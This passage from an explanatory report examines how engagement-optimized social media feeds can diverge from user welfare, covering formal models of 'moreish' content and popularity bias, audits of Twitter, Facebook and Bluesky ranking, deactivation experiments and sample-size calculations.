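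Now suppose that a launch has lengthened the average session from 10 posts to 14. Any of three changes could have done it.

| What changed | p | q | v | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the old feed) | 0 | 0.90 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Posts hold her interest for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Posts are more moreish | 0.8 | 0.90 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| She needs more posts to get what she came for | 0 | 0.93 | 1.4 | 14 | 5.6 |

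The company observes T but not S, so it can't tell the three launches apart. One made the user 40% better off, and the other two made her about 40% worse off. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the average session is 14 posts in all three cases.

In the bottom row, p is zero, so she has no trouble stopping. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have done. They prove that, within the model, if the feed that maximizes session length is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value.

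This is where the party host needs to know what is in the bowl. Refilling the chips may harm the guest, but refilling the salad is fine, because people who eat a lot of salad have usually wanted it. Engagement is a sound proxy for utility if everything the platform could show resembles salad, in the sense that no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on the loss in that case. If moreishness never exceeds α and value always stays within β of some typical value v₀, then maximizing engagement costs the user at most

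2βT + α(v₀+β)/(1−α)

where T is the length of a session on the feed that would be best for her. With α = 0.05, β = 0.02, v₀ = 2 and T = 10, this comes to about 0.5 out of a utility of roughly 10, which most designers could live with. With α = 0.9 it comes to 18.6. That is more than she had to lose, so the guarantee is worthless.

The conditions apply to everything the platform could select, including material it rarely shows today. A restaurant owner knows roughly how healthy the dishes are and adds new ones slowly. A feed draws on a huge, changing stock of posts, and engineers who tune it for engagement will find any posts that increase engagement while making users worse off.

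### Telling them apart

Satisfaction surveys could supply the missing information, but it matters which sessions a team compares. The feed with p = 0.8 and v = 2 cut her utility from 10 to 6. By Kleinberg and colleagues' formula for sessions of a given length, her average utility on this feed is 2.9 for sessions of 10 posts and 8.2 for sessions of 20. A long session on this feed usually means that she found a lot worth seeing. An analyst who plotted satisfaction against session length would correctly conclude that her longer sessions are better, but might then wrongly approve the launch that made her worse off. To judge the launch, the team has to run a randomized test and compare survey answers from people on the new feed with answers from people on the old one.

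If p is greater than q, average utility eventually falls as sessions get longer, because the longest sessions consist mostly of posts that only the impulsive self wanted. A plot that rises and then falls suggests that the content is valuable but very moreish.

A company could also ask people how long they want to spend and compare the answer with how long they actually spend. Someone who wants 10 posts and sees 14 has a p of about 0.8. But a gap of zero is a poor target, because the best feed for the user in the last column of the first table still leaves her seeing one post more than she wanted, and people who have deleted the app have no gap at all.

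Changes to the interface can also help show whether content is moreish. A break reminder can be modelled as a post that tempts nobody, has no value and leaves the user's interest unchanged. If one post in ten on the p = 0.9 feed becomes a break, her sessions shrink from 19 items to 15.4 and her utility rises from 1 to 4.6. On a feed with no moreishness, the same breaks only waste her time, and her utility drops from 10 to 8.9. So if many people leave when a break appears, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay instead encourages people to continue. If turning it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

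The same reasoning applies to how many videos a page suggests. More suggestions give the reflective self a better choice, but each thumbnail is another chance to tempt the impulsive self. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten will is 65%. A company that sets the number to maximize session length will therefore tend to show too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct an example in which it shows too few.

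### Missing the enthusiasts

Engagement can mislead even when every user picks what is best for her. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a service that shows two items at each visit, each either popular or niche. The user takes whichever she values more, or neither if she has something better to do, with some random variation from visit to visit. In their main example, everyone values a popular item at 1. A niche item is worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, averaging zero across all users. If 1 user in 100 is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to her.

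Engagement here means that the user picks an item. When both items are popular, she picks one on 84% of visits. If a niche item replaces one of them, fans pick something almost every time, but everyone else does so on only 76% of visits. Fans are rare, so average engagement falls by about 10%, but average utility rises by more than a quarter. A pick counts the same whether the user quite likes the item or adores it, so a fan's engagement can rise by at most 16 percentage points, from 84% to 100%, however much her utility rises.

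Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a service maximizes engagement by showing only popular items. It then never discovers who the fans are. This is an extreme form of popularity bias, the tendency of recommender systems to favour what is already popular.

Their remedy is to show one niche item and one popular item at first and see which the user picks. The service keeps showing both as long as her picks suggest that she is at least as likely to be a fan as she seemed at the start, and otherwise switches to popular items. Fans are almost certain to pick the niche item, while other people do so about 9% of the time, so a typical non-fan sees the mixture for only one or two visits. The loss of engagement therefore depends on how much the company values later visits. If each visit counts for 90% as much as the one before, the remedy lowers engagement by 1.2% and raises utility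 by 51.1% compared with always showing popular items. At 99%, engagement falls by 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%.

These gains are averages. The fans get all of them, while everyone else loses a little during the trial. The gains also depend on the assumption that the rarer a taste is, the stronger it is. If the 1 user in 100 valued niche items at 5 instead of 99, the average gain would be only about 2%. Besbes and colleagues simulated a simpler remedy with other patterns of taste. The service knows nothing about users' tastes in advance, so it shows a mixture for a fixed number of visits, then only the kind that the user picked more often. Engagement and utility again conflicted when few people liked the niche items.

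Real services are not in the extreme case. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which models viewing on Netflix, estimates that giving everyone the same list of the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12%. Netflix therefore has a commercial reason to learn what people like, at least when their tastes aren't too unusual. A milder bias towards popular items can remain despite this incentive. Both algorithms tested in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) tended to favour popular music artists, and recommendations matched users' habits least well for those with little interest in popular items.

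A designer should respond to the two mechanisms differently. A break reminder doesn't help a jazz enthusiast who has never seen any jazz in her feed. A more varied feed may not help someone who can't stop scrolling, and could make things worse for him if some of the added items are tempting.

### What she would do instead

Kleinberg and colleagues study how long a user stays. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, study what she picks. In their model every option has an enrichment, which is its real value to her, and a temptation, which is its pull on her in the moment. She picks the option with the highest

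choice score = λ × enrichment + (1−λ) × temptation

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that real value carries in her choices. Her options always include something to do away from the platform.

Recommending enriching things is therefore not enough. One author ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

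Anwar and colleagues describe two users, one who would otherwise gamble online and one who should be preparing for an exam. With invented numbers, suppose λ = 0.25, gambling has an enrichment of 0 and a choice score of 6, and exam preparation has an enrichment of 10 and a choice score of 4.75.

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Enrichment she gets if she would otherwise gamble | Enrichment she gets if she would otherwise study |
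|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 0 | 10 |
| Lecture on language models | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | 0 | 10 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Science show and cat video | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |

The lecture is the most enriching item on the platform, but neither user watches it. The would-be gambler does best with the science show, which is tempting enough to compete with gambling. The student does best with nothing, or with something dull enough that she goes back to studying. Offering the cat video alongside the science show makes the gambler worse off, because she picks the cat video. Under revealed preference, by contrast, an extra option is harmless because anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it.

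Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy in each round is to recommend the single item with the highest expected enrichment, including the enrichment the user gets if she turns it down. If the platform doesn't know which type of user she is, it should recommend the science show when the chance that she would otherwise gamble is above one half, and the lecture when it is below.

The proof assumes that the platform knows every item's enrichment and temptation. To estimate them, Anwar and colleagues combine past choices with ratings, assuming that people give more weight to real value when they rate something than when they pick it. They also need to know how enriching people's time away from the platform is, which they suggest measuring with a short survey. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their method produced more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings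 or clicks, even when it had to estimate these quantities. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when people's alternatives were poor, because it kept them away from something worse.

A further test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the data did not record which films each person had been offered. Anwar and colleagues simulated this missing information, fitted their model to the resulting data, and then tested their method on simulated users who behaved as the fitted model predicted. The results show that the method works if the model describes people accurately, but they do not test that assumption. Anwar and colleagues also say that the model suits YouTube or Netflix, where people choose from a page, better than social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same.

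*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* tests recommenders that sometimes recommend nothing, using a simulated city in which 250 travellers choose leisure outings over 60 days. One version filters out a suggestion unless the outing will probably be worth the travel, and another does so unless the expected regret is low enough. An ordinary recommender raised the average utility of a trip from 0.05 to 0.09, but 40% of travellers ended up worse off than if they had chosen for themselves. With the regret filter, the average rose to 0.24 and the share worse off fell to 31%. A recommender with perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes reached 0.38, so the regret filter closed about half of the gap between the ordinary recommender and the perfectly informed one.

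The filtered system stayed silent on 45% of occasions, compared with 33% for the ordinary one. Much stricter filters did worse because they blocked good suggestions along with bad ones. The travellers are invented, and looking at a post doesn't require a drive across town, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be on a feed. A feed could apply the same idea by no longer loading posts when none is likely to be better than what the user would otherwise do, but few platforms could judge that with confidence.

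### Where the assumptions matter

The two-self model gives no weight to the impulsive self's pleasure because it takes reflective preference as the standard of welfare. Someone who used experienced utility as the standard would object that people enjoy much of what they watch on impulse. If each post in the second phase gave the user enjoyment worth 0.5, her utility on the p = 0.9 feed would be 5.5 instead of 1. If the enjoyment were worth more than W, longer sessions would always be better for her. We therefore can't use the model to settle whether a moreish feed is bad for people, because it assumes that, on reflection, they don't value the time they spend there on impulse.

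The outside option matters just as much, but as long as she visits, T doesn't depend on W. On the p = 0.9 feed with v = 2, someone waiting for a bus, with W = 0.5, gets a utility of 10.5 from her 19 posts. With W = 1 she would see the same 19 posts and get 1, and with W = 1.2 she would lose 2.8, so she would stay away. A platform can't distinguish the first two cases by behaviour in the app. Low values of W may not be typical. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of all social media sessions conflict with other important goals. Not all of those sessions are mistakes, since people sometimes have good reason to put a goal off for ten minutes.

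*Before You Scroll Again* also replaces the idea of two systems fighting for control with a single calculation, made in the moment, that combines the expected reward, the effort required and the value of the alternatives given up. If that is right, reminding people of what else they could be doing may help as much as changing the posts. The two-self formulas could still describe people's behavior, but p would depend on a person's circumstances as well as on the content.

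The reflective self is also implausibly well informed. She needn't know p or q, but she must correctly predict how much a visit will be worth to her on average, and she stays away if that value is negative. A feed in this model therefore can't leave her worse off on average than if it didn't exist, though it can waste nearly all of the benefit she might have had.

Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, describe a less careful user, who scrolls for as long as the posts seem worth the cost of seeing the next one. That cost grows as the session goes on, but she notices only part of it. Suppose that each post is worth 1 to her and that the true cost reaches 1 at the 21st. If she noticed the whole cost, she would stop there, about 14 better off than if she had never started. If she notices a quarter of it, she continues to the 41st post and ends up about 14 worse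 off than if she had never started. She doesn't learn to log in less, because the model fixes how often she logs in. Users like her never suddenly quit, and a company could keep increasing both their engagement and their losses indefinitely.

A far-sighted user can also train the feed by refusing tempting posts. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead she must look for this to be worthwhile when most other users' behaviour pushes the system towards tempting content. If better content is worth 5 to her and tempting content 4, she must look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If tempting content is worth 4.5, she must look more than 10 ahead, because she gives up more with each refusal and gains less in the end. Users who look less far ahead choose the tempting posts and are shown more of them. An extra click to signal lack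 of interest makes steering the feed easier. In the first case, if tempting posts hold her for twice as long and the click reduces her utility by 0.5, the threshold drops from 5 to 3.5. So evidence that some people manage to steer their feeds would not show that most can.

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that posts are independent draws from an unchanging mixture. They argue this is reasonable when sessions are short compared with the stock of suitable posts, and they get similar behaviour from a version in which her interest fades steadily instead of ending at a random moment. But a system that adjusts to what she watches could show her more moreish posts as the session goes on. If p had risen from 0.8 to 0.9 by the time she lost interest, she would see nine unwanted posts on average instead of four. The model also holds her tastes fixed, although habits that form over months may account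 for much of overuse.

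## Checking whether a feed shows people what they say they want

Researchers can use a model to explain how a feed might hold people's attention without serving them, but not to show that any particular feed does. The most direct check is an item-level audit, in which researchers show people posts from their own feeds and ask whether they want to see similar posts. Outsiders can run one without the platform's cooperation.

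### How an audit works

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. Their procedure had five steps:

1. **Capture the ranked feed.** Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for them. It covered the page while it worked, so nobody saw the tweets early.
2. **Capture a baseline at the same moment.** The researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the participant followed.
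3. **Hide the source.** They shuffled the two sets together.
4. **Ask the same questions about every tweet.** Did the participant want to see tweets like it on Twitter? How did its author seem to feel, and how did it make the participant feel? If it was political, was the author hostile to the other side?
5. **Compare the averages.** They divided each difference by the SD of the answers about baseline tweets.

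Suppose someone's feed is full of angry tweets. She may simply follow angry people, in which case the baseline, made up of the newest tweets from those accounts, will be just as angry. Or she may like the angriest things her friends write, and the ranking puts them higher in her feed as a result. The baseline can't test this second explanation, so researchers have to ask her whether she likes those tweets.

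### What Twitter's ranking added

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with newest tweets (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
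| Wish to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking chose much angrier tweets, and users only slightly preferred its selections. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would mean that users rated a random tweet from the ranked feed above a random tweet from the baseline about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be only 45%. Yet people in Twitter's holdout group, who had a chronological feed, saw far fewer posts a day, so ranking seems to have greatly increased how much people used Twitter but barely changed how much they wanted what they saw.

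The overall average also hid the result for politics. A team that looked only at that average, +0.06, would have passed the feed, so an audit should report each major kind of content separately.

Milli and colleagues had expected readers of the ranked feed to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for retention and people in a good mood should be more likely to return. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety as well as more happiness. Since readers can misjudge an author's mood or politics, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels showed the same general pattern.

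These numbers describe Twitter in February 2023. X has changed its ranking since then, so the effects may no longer be the same size. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the basic human values expressed in posts from the feeds of 715 US users and examined which posts the ranking amplified. They also conclude that the feed is out of line with users' values, and they trace the mismatch to tensions in engagement itself.

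### Ranking the same tweets by people's answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if they did not, and 0 if they were indifferent. The feed kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty and broke ties at random. Its tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement feed, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and contained less political hostility.

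Almost all of the fall in hostility, however, came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Suppose a Democrat's feed contains two tweets attacking Republicans and two attacking Democrats, and she rejects only the second pair. Ranking by her answers would halve the number of attacks in her feed, but both remaining attacks would be on Republicans. The simulated feed also became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the reader's opponents. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

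Changing how ties were broken largely removed the problem. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, so a designer can choose among them without showing anyone a tweet they rated lower. When Milli and colleagues broke ties against tweets hostile to an out-group, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) did not find the political tilt that some other studies report. Young adults curated news feeds according to what they said they wanted, and these feeds were about as politically diverse as one that maximized engagement. However, 30% of the interviewees were political independents, who may have had less reason to favour one side. The curated feeds also had less in common with the engagement feed than randomly ordered feeds did, which suggests that people wanted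 items near the top that engagement ranking had put lower down.

### Quick choices and people's own groups

On Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preference would apparently show people less from their own group. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, define groups by race in the United States and by religion in India. They argue that people are more biased when they act automatically than when they deliberate. A system trained on quick reactions should therefore learn more bias than one trained on careful decisions.

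The researchers first tested this in a laboratory experiment. The 981 participants chose films recommended by strangers, whose names signalled their race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the others. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

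A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant own-group preference in either condition, so the evidence that hurry biases people's choices is fairly weak. But the algorithms trained on these choices favoured own-group recommendations, by 3.3 places for rushed choices and 1.9 for unhurried ones. Ranking can turn a slight preference into a consistent one. If people click on 5.1% of posts from their own group and 5.0% of other posts, and a model has no other way to tell the posts apart, sorting by predicted clicks will put every own-group post first.

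In the audit, 662 US Facebook users shared their screens with an interviewer and rated every post from a person in the first 60 items of their feeds, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook ranked those from their own racial group 1.19 places higher. This shift is small in a list of 60, but it put own-group posts in the least-wanted quarter about level with other posts in the next quarter up. Among 200 users in India, the equivalent advantage for posts from people of the user's own religion was 1.11 places.

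For 104 of the US users, Agan and colleagues also recorded recent likes, reactions and comments. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts these users said they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the ten Facebook ranked highest, and 59.9% of the last ten they had interacted with. On this measure, Facebook's ranking fell between users' stated preferences and their behavior.

Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable bias, and the data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places. Agan and colleagues expected this because people say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. But friend suggestions and the feed differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

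Politeness could produce the same pattern in the main feed. If people overstate their interest in posts from friends of another race, a ranking that matched their real wishes would look biased against those friends. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked had guessed. They also argue that politeness should have distorted the results for friend suggestions too. This second reply is weaker because, for friend suggestions, they asked participants how familiar each person was, which gives people much less reason to be polite.

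Milli and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Facebook's because people endorse their political loyalties on reflection, but not a preference for their own race. Self-presentation may also contribute. Many people would be embarrassed to say they'd rather skip posts from friends of another race, but few would mind saying so about political opponents. Either way, a designer can't assume that asking people what they want will broaden their feeds.

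### Sources of error

The simulated Twitter feed selected ten tweets from only about twenty, and engagement ranking had already picked roughly half of those. Users might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but reordering the tweets can't show this if the pool contains hardly any such posts. A platform choosing from millions of posts could get a very different result.

Answering the same questions about twenty tweets is also tedious. Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks and shuffled the tweets, which spread any fatigue across both feeds. Careless answers mostly add noise, which makes real differences look smaller. Fatigue may therefore help explain why the overall preference was only 0.06 SD, but it is unlikely to have caused the large difference in anger.

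Self-presentation can distort the comparison more because it may affect one feed more than the other. Someone who wants to seem thoughtful may say she doesn't want celebrity gossip even if she enjoys it. If engagement ranking selects more gossip, her answers will make that feed look worse than she thinks it is, and shuffling doesn't correct this.

The newest-first baseline has a different weakness, since years of ranking have influenced it. People follow accounts that the algorithm showed them, and authors learn to write what it rewards. In a field experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that the algorithmic feed led users to follow political activists, whom they kept following after switching the feed off. Because the newest-first feed includes these effects of past ranking, the audit probably understates how much engagement ranking has changed what people see.

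The 806 participants were not representative of Twitter users. They were younger, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a national survey. The averages also count every tweet equally, although one upsetting tweet may matter more to someone than nine dull ones. Ratings made seconds after reading a tweet cannot show whether a feed affects people's overall wellbeing.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

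Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building the feeds themselves and having people use them over time. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) did this in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms for its users. They recruited 2,000 US users, all Democrats or Republicans, and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

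| Feed | How it chose and ordered posts |
|---|---|
| Reverse-chronological | Newest first |
| Engagement-based | Took the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky and favoured those similar to what the user had engaged with before |
| "Diversified extremity" | Also predicted engagement, but lowered political posts that were toxic or came from people who posted more than five times a day, and raised constructive ones |

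Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed most increased moral outrage and political content, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts alone at 57.3% after the election. The redesigned feed showed less toxic content than the engagement feed in both periods.

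The redesign's ranking formula penalized toxic political posts directly, so the researchers built in part of the reduction in those posts. Kellogg Insight instead presents the redesign as turning down the loudest accounts without judging content. The formula also gave constructive posts a bonus, but the redesigned feed showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed. About 10% of the posts that a classifier labelled constructive also expressed outrage, which the engagement feed amplified. The very frequent posters whom the redesign pushed down wrote more constructive posts than other people, as well as more toxic ones. Designers need to check how the whole formula changes a feed, since one term can cancel the effect of another.

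Much of the toxicity came from outside participants' networks, where 15.8% of posts were toxic at the peak, compared with 10.0% of posts from inside them. Participants did not seem to seek out toxic posts, since their engagement with them was 1.56 percentage points lower on the engagement feed than on the newest-first feed. A hostile post near the top of someone's feed may therefore be poor evidence even of their revealed preference, because other people's clicks may have put it there.

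Brady and colleagues measured enjoyment by asking participants each week how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with four statements about using Bluesky and three about its content. After the election, people on the redesigned feed enjoyed the platform more than people on the engagement feed, and Northwestern University describes the experience as otherwise comparable. These answers reflect weeks of use, an advantage over rating twenty tweets in one sitting. However, one of the four statements about the platform was "I intend to keep using Bluesky after the study", so the measure combines enjoyment with expected retention.

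Questions about the whole experience also can't replace questions about individual posts, because people can honestly say how much they like a platform and still be wrong about what it shows them. Before the election, people on the engagement feed estimated the share of toxic political content on Bluesky to be 3.75 percentage points lower than people on the newest-first feed did, even though they had been seeing more of it.

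The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a platform could adopt the redesign without losing users. Of the 1,834 people who tried their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study, and neither dropout nor weekly logins differed significantly between the three groups. But everyone was instructed to log in twice a day, which would hide much of any difference in how often people wanted to return. After the election, people on the redesigned feed logged in an estimated 0.54 fewer times a week than people on the engagement feed, and the margin of error includes a drop of about three logins a week. Bluesky's users also lean left, so a platform with different users would have to run its own test, without telling participants how often to log in.

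## Measuring whether a feed makes people better or worse off

The Bluesky participants could say each week whether they were enjoying the app. It is harder to find out whether a feed makes someone's life better or worse, partly because this means measuring both the effect of using a platform at all and the effect of its ranking on those who use it. Researchers study the effect of use by paying people to stop, and the effect of ranking by changing the feeds of people who continue.

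Measuring the effect of quitting an app can mislead about the effect of changing its ranking, and vice versa. Suppose the current ranking leaves a user 0.05 SD worse off than she would be without the app, while a better ranking would leave her 0.05 SD better off. An experiment that pays people to quit would correctly show that quitting helps, but switching to the better ranking would help twice as much. And a test that finds no difference between two rankings can't rule out that both leave users worse off than they would be without the app.

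Comparing heavy users with light users can't show whether a feed makes people better or worse off, since unhappy people may scroll more. Random assignment avoids this problem. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) also tried the standard non-experimental methods on their own data, and the results differed from those of their experiment in unpredictable directions.

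### Paying people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which a random group of Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They spent less time online and more time on activities such as watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Their subjective wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

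After four weeks without Facebook, participants continued to use it less and valued it less. Economists often measure the decision utility of a free product by asking how much money someone would need to give it up. If a month without Facebook lowers that amount, people may have asked for more at first out of habit, or because they misjudged what life without it would be like. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much people gain from the product. But Facebook may really have been worth less to participants after a month away, because they had lost touch with what was happening there.

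The larger experiment took place before the 2020 presidential election, with about twenty times as many people. Meta's researchers ran it jointly with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta invited users through a message at the top of their feeds. The main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay away for six weeks. The others were offered $25 to stay away for only the first week, so both groups were offered money to deactivate their accounts. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

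People who had left Facebook for six weeks were 0.060 SD better off, on an index of the three answers, than those who had left for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041 SD. These effects are small compared with that of the average psychological intervention in one review, which improved people's emotional state by 0.27 SD, more than four times the Facebook effect.

The Instagram result is also less certain. Allcott and colleagues tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, so about three would look significant at the usual 5% level even if deactivation had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the Facebook result remained clearly significant and the Instagram result did not.

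Data from participants' phones showed that most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram estimate is therefore the effect of replacing Instagram with other apps. It doesn't measure the effect of spending that time with friends or asleep.

The survey question falls between experienced and remembered utility, because it asks how much of the time people felt a certain way but relies on their memory. These people had all chosen to use the platform, so it had positive decision utility for them, yet on average they felt slightly better without it. They weren't necessarily making a mistake, since people may use Facebook to follow the news or a cousin's pregnancy and accept a slightly worse mood in exchange.

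The study excluded anyone who needed more than $25 a week to leave the platform, and those may be the people who benefit most from it or depend on it most. Participants also knew that they had quit, which could have influenced how they said they felt.

### Use that people try to prevent

*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, comes closer to measuring reflective preference. When the researchers let people limit their own future screen time, use fell substantially. Someone with perfect self-control wouldn't need such limits, because she would simply stop when she had planned to. People who use them must expect to want more screen time later than they now want for themselves.

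The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Someone who spends 100 minutes a day would spend 69 if she could stick to her plans. This is close to the earlier example, where a user wanted ten posts but saw fourteen, so 29% were unwanted. The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as on what people did.

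The experiment also suggested that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how current use forms habits. A survey that asked users how much less time they would like to spend might therefore understate the problem. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), recommends measures that help people act on their own long-run preferences.

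The experiment doesn't show that a third of social media use makes people unhappy. People who left Facebook in 2020 gave up all their use of it, wanted and unwanted, and felt only 0.06 SD better. The unwanted use may have lowered their mood only slightly, or they may have spent those minutes on other apps in the same way. Losing the use they valued may also have offset some of the benefit. The 31% figure also doesn't separate the effect of ranking from other causes, such as having a phone within reach all day.

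### Wishing that everyone would leave

These experiments each test what happens when a person changes her own use while her friends don't change theirs. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked US college students about both that situation and one in which everyone around them stopped too. The students' answers could affect real payments and deactivations, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. More than 1,000 students took part, according to the researchers' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), and a campus-wide deactivation of a platform would last four weeks.

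The main estimates in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* are these:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| What a user would need to be paid to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave, herself included | $28 | $10 |
| Share of active users who are worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

The first two rows are consistent with each other. A student who quits TikTok by herself misses what her friends are watching and talking about, which wouldn't happen if everyone quit. She might therefore stay on TikTok even though she wishes nobody used it.

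TikTok is worth $59 to the average user if other people's use stays the same, as the usual measure assumes, but −$28 if the choice also covers everyone else's use. Both amounts measure decision utility, but for different choices. The difference doesn't depend on users lacking self-control or misjudging their own interests. A platform could therefore see retention rise, and find that its users prefer staying to leaving, partly because being off the platform has become worse.

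The students had never lived on a campus without TikTok, so they had to guess what it would be like. People who left Facebook in 2018 valued it differently afterwards, which is a reason to doubt such guesses, though we can't infer from this in which direction they are wrong. College students also live unusually close to their friends, so the trap may be weaker for someone like a 50-year-old who uses Instagram to look at gardens.

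### How many people a test needs

If leaving Facebook improves people's mood by 0.06 SD, reordering its posts will probably do less. A short calculation shows that a test needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to detect an effect of d SD, and also shows how to interpret a test that detects no effect.

Suppose a researcher divides 2n people equally at random between two feeds. The difference between the groups' average wellbeing has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2/n) SD. By convention, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect d must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting d = 2.8√(2/n) and solving for n gives

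n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group.

| True effect (SD) | People needed per group | An effect of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 215 | The average psychological intervention |
| 0.09 | 1,940 | Leaving Facebook in 2018 |
| 0.06 | 4,360 | Leaving Facebook in 2020 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | |
| 0.02 | 39,250 | A third of the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020 |

An experiment needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Researchers can reduce that number by surveying everyone before the experiment as well as after it. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of r, the experiment needs only 1 − r² times as many people, or about half as many when r = 0.7. Researchers also have to recruit extra people to make up for those who drop out.

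Many experiments are far too small to detect effects like these. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which asked people to stop using AI, recruited 625 participants to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD and expected a fifth of them to drop out. The remaining 500, split equally, would be more than enough to detect an effect of that size. But an experiment with as many people would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting the effect of leaving Facebook.

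According to Cunningham and colleagues, people at the platforms have found that ranking changes can alter how many users report a particular experience, such as harassment, but seldom affect wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect.

### Changing the feed

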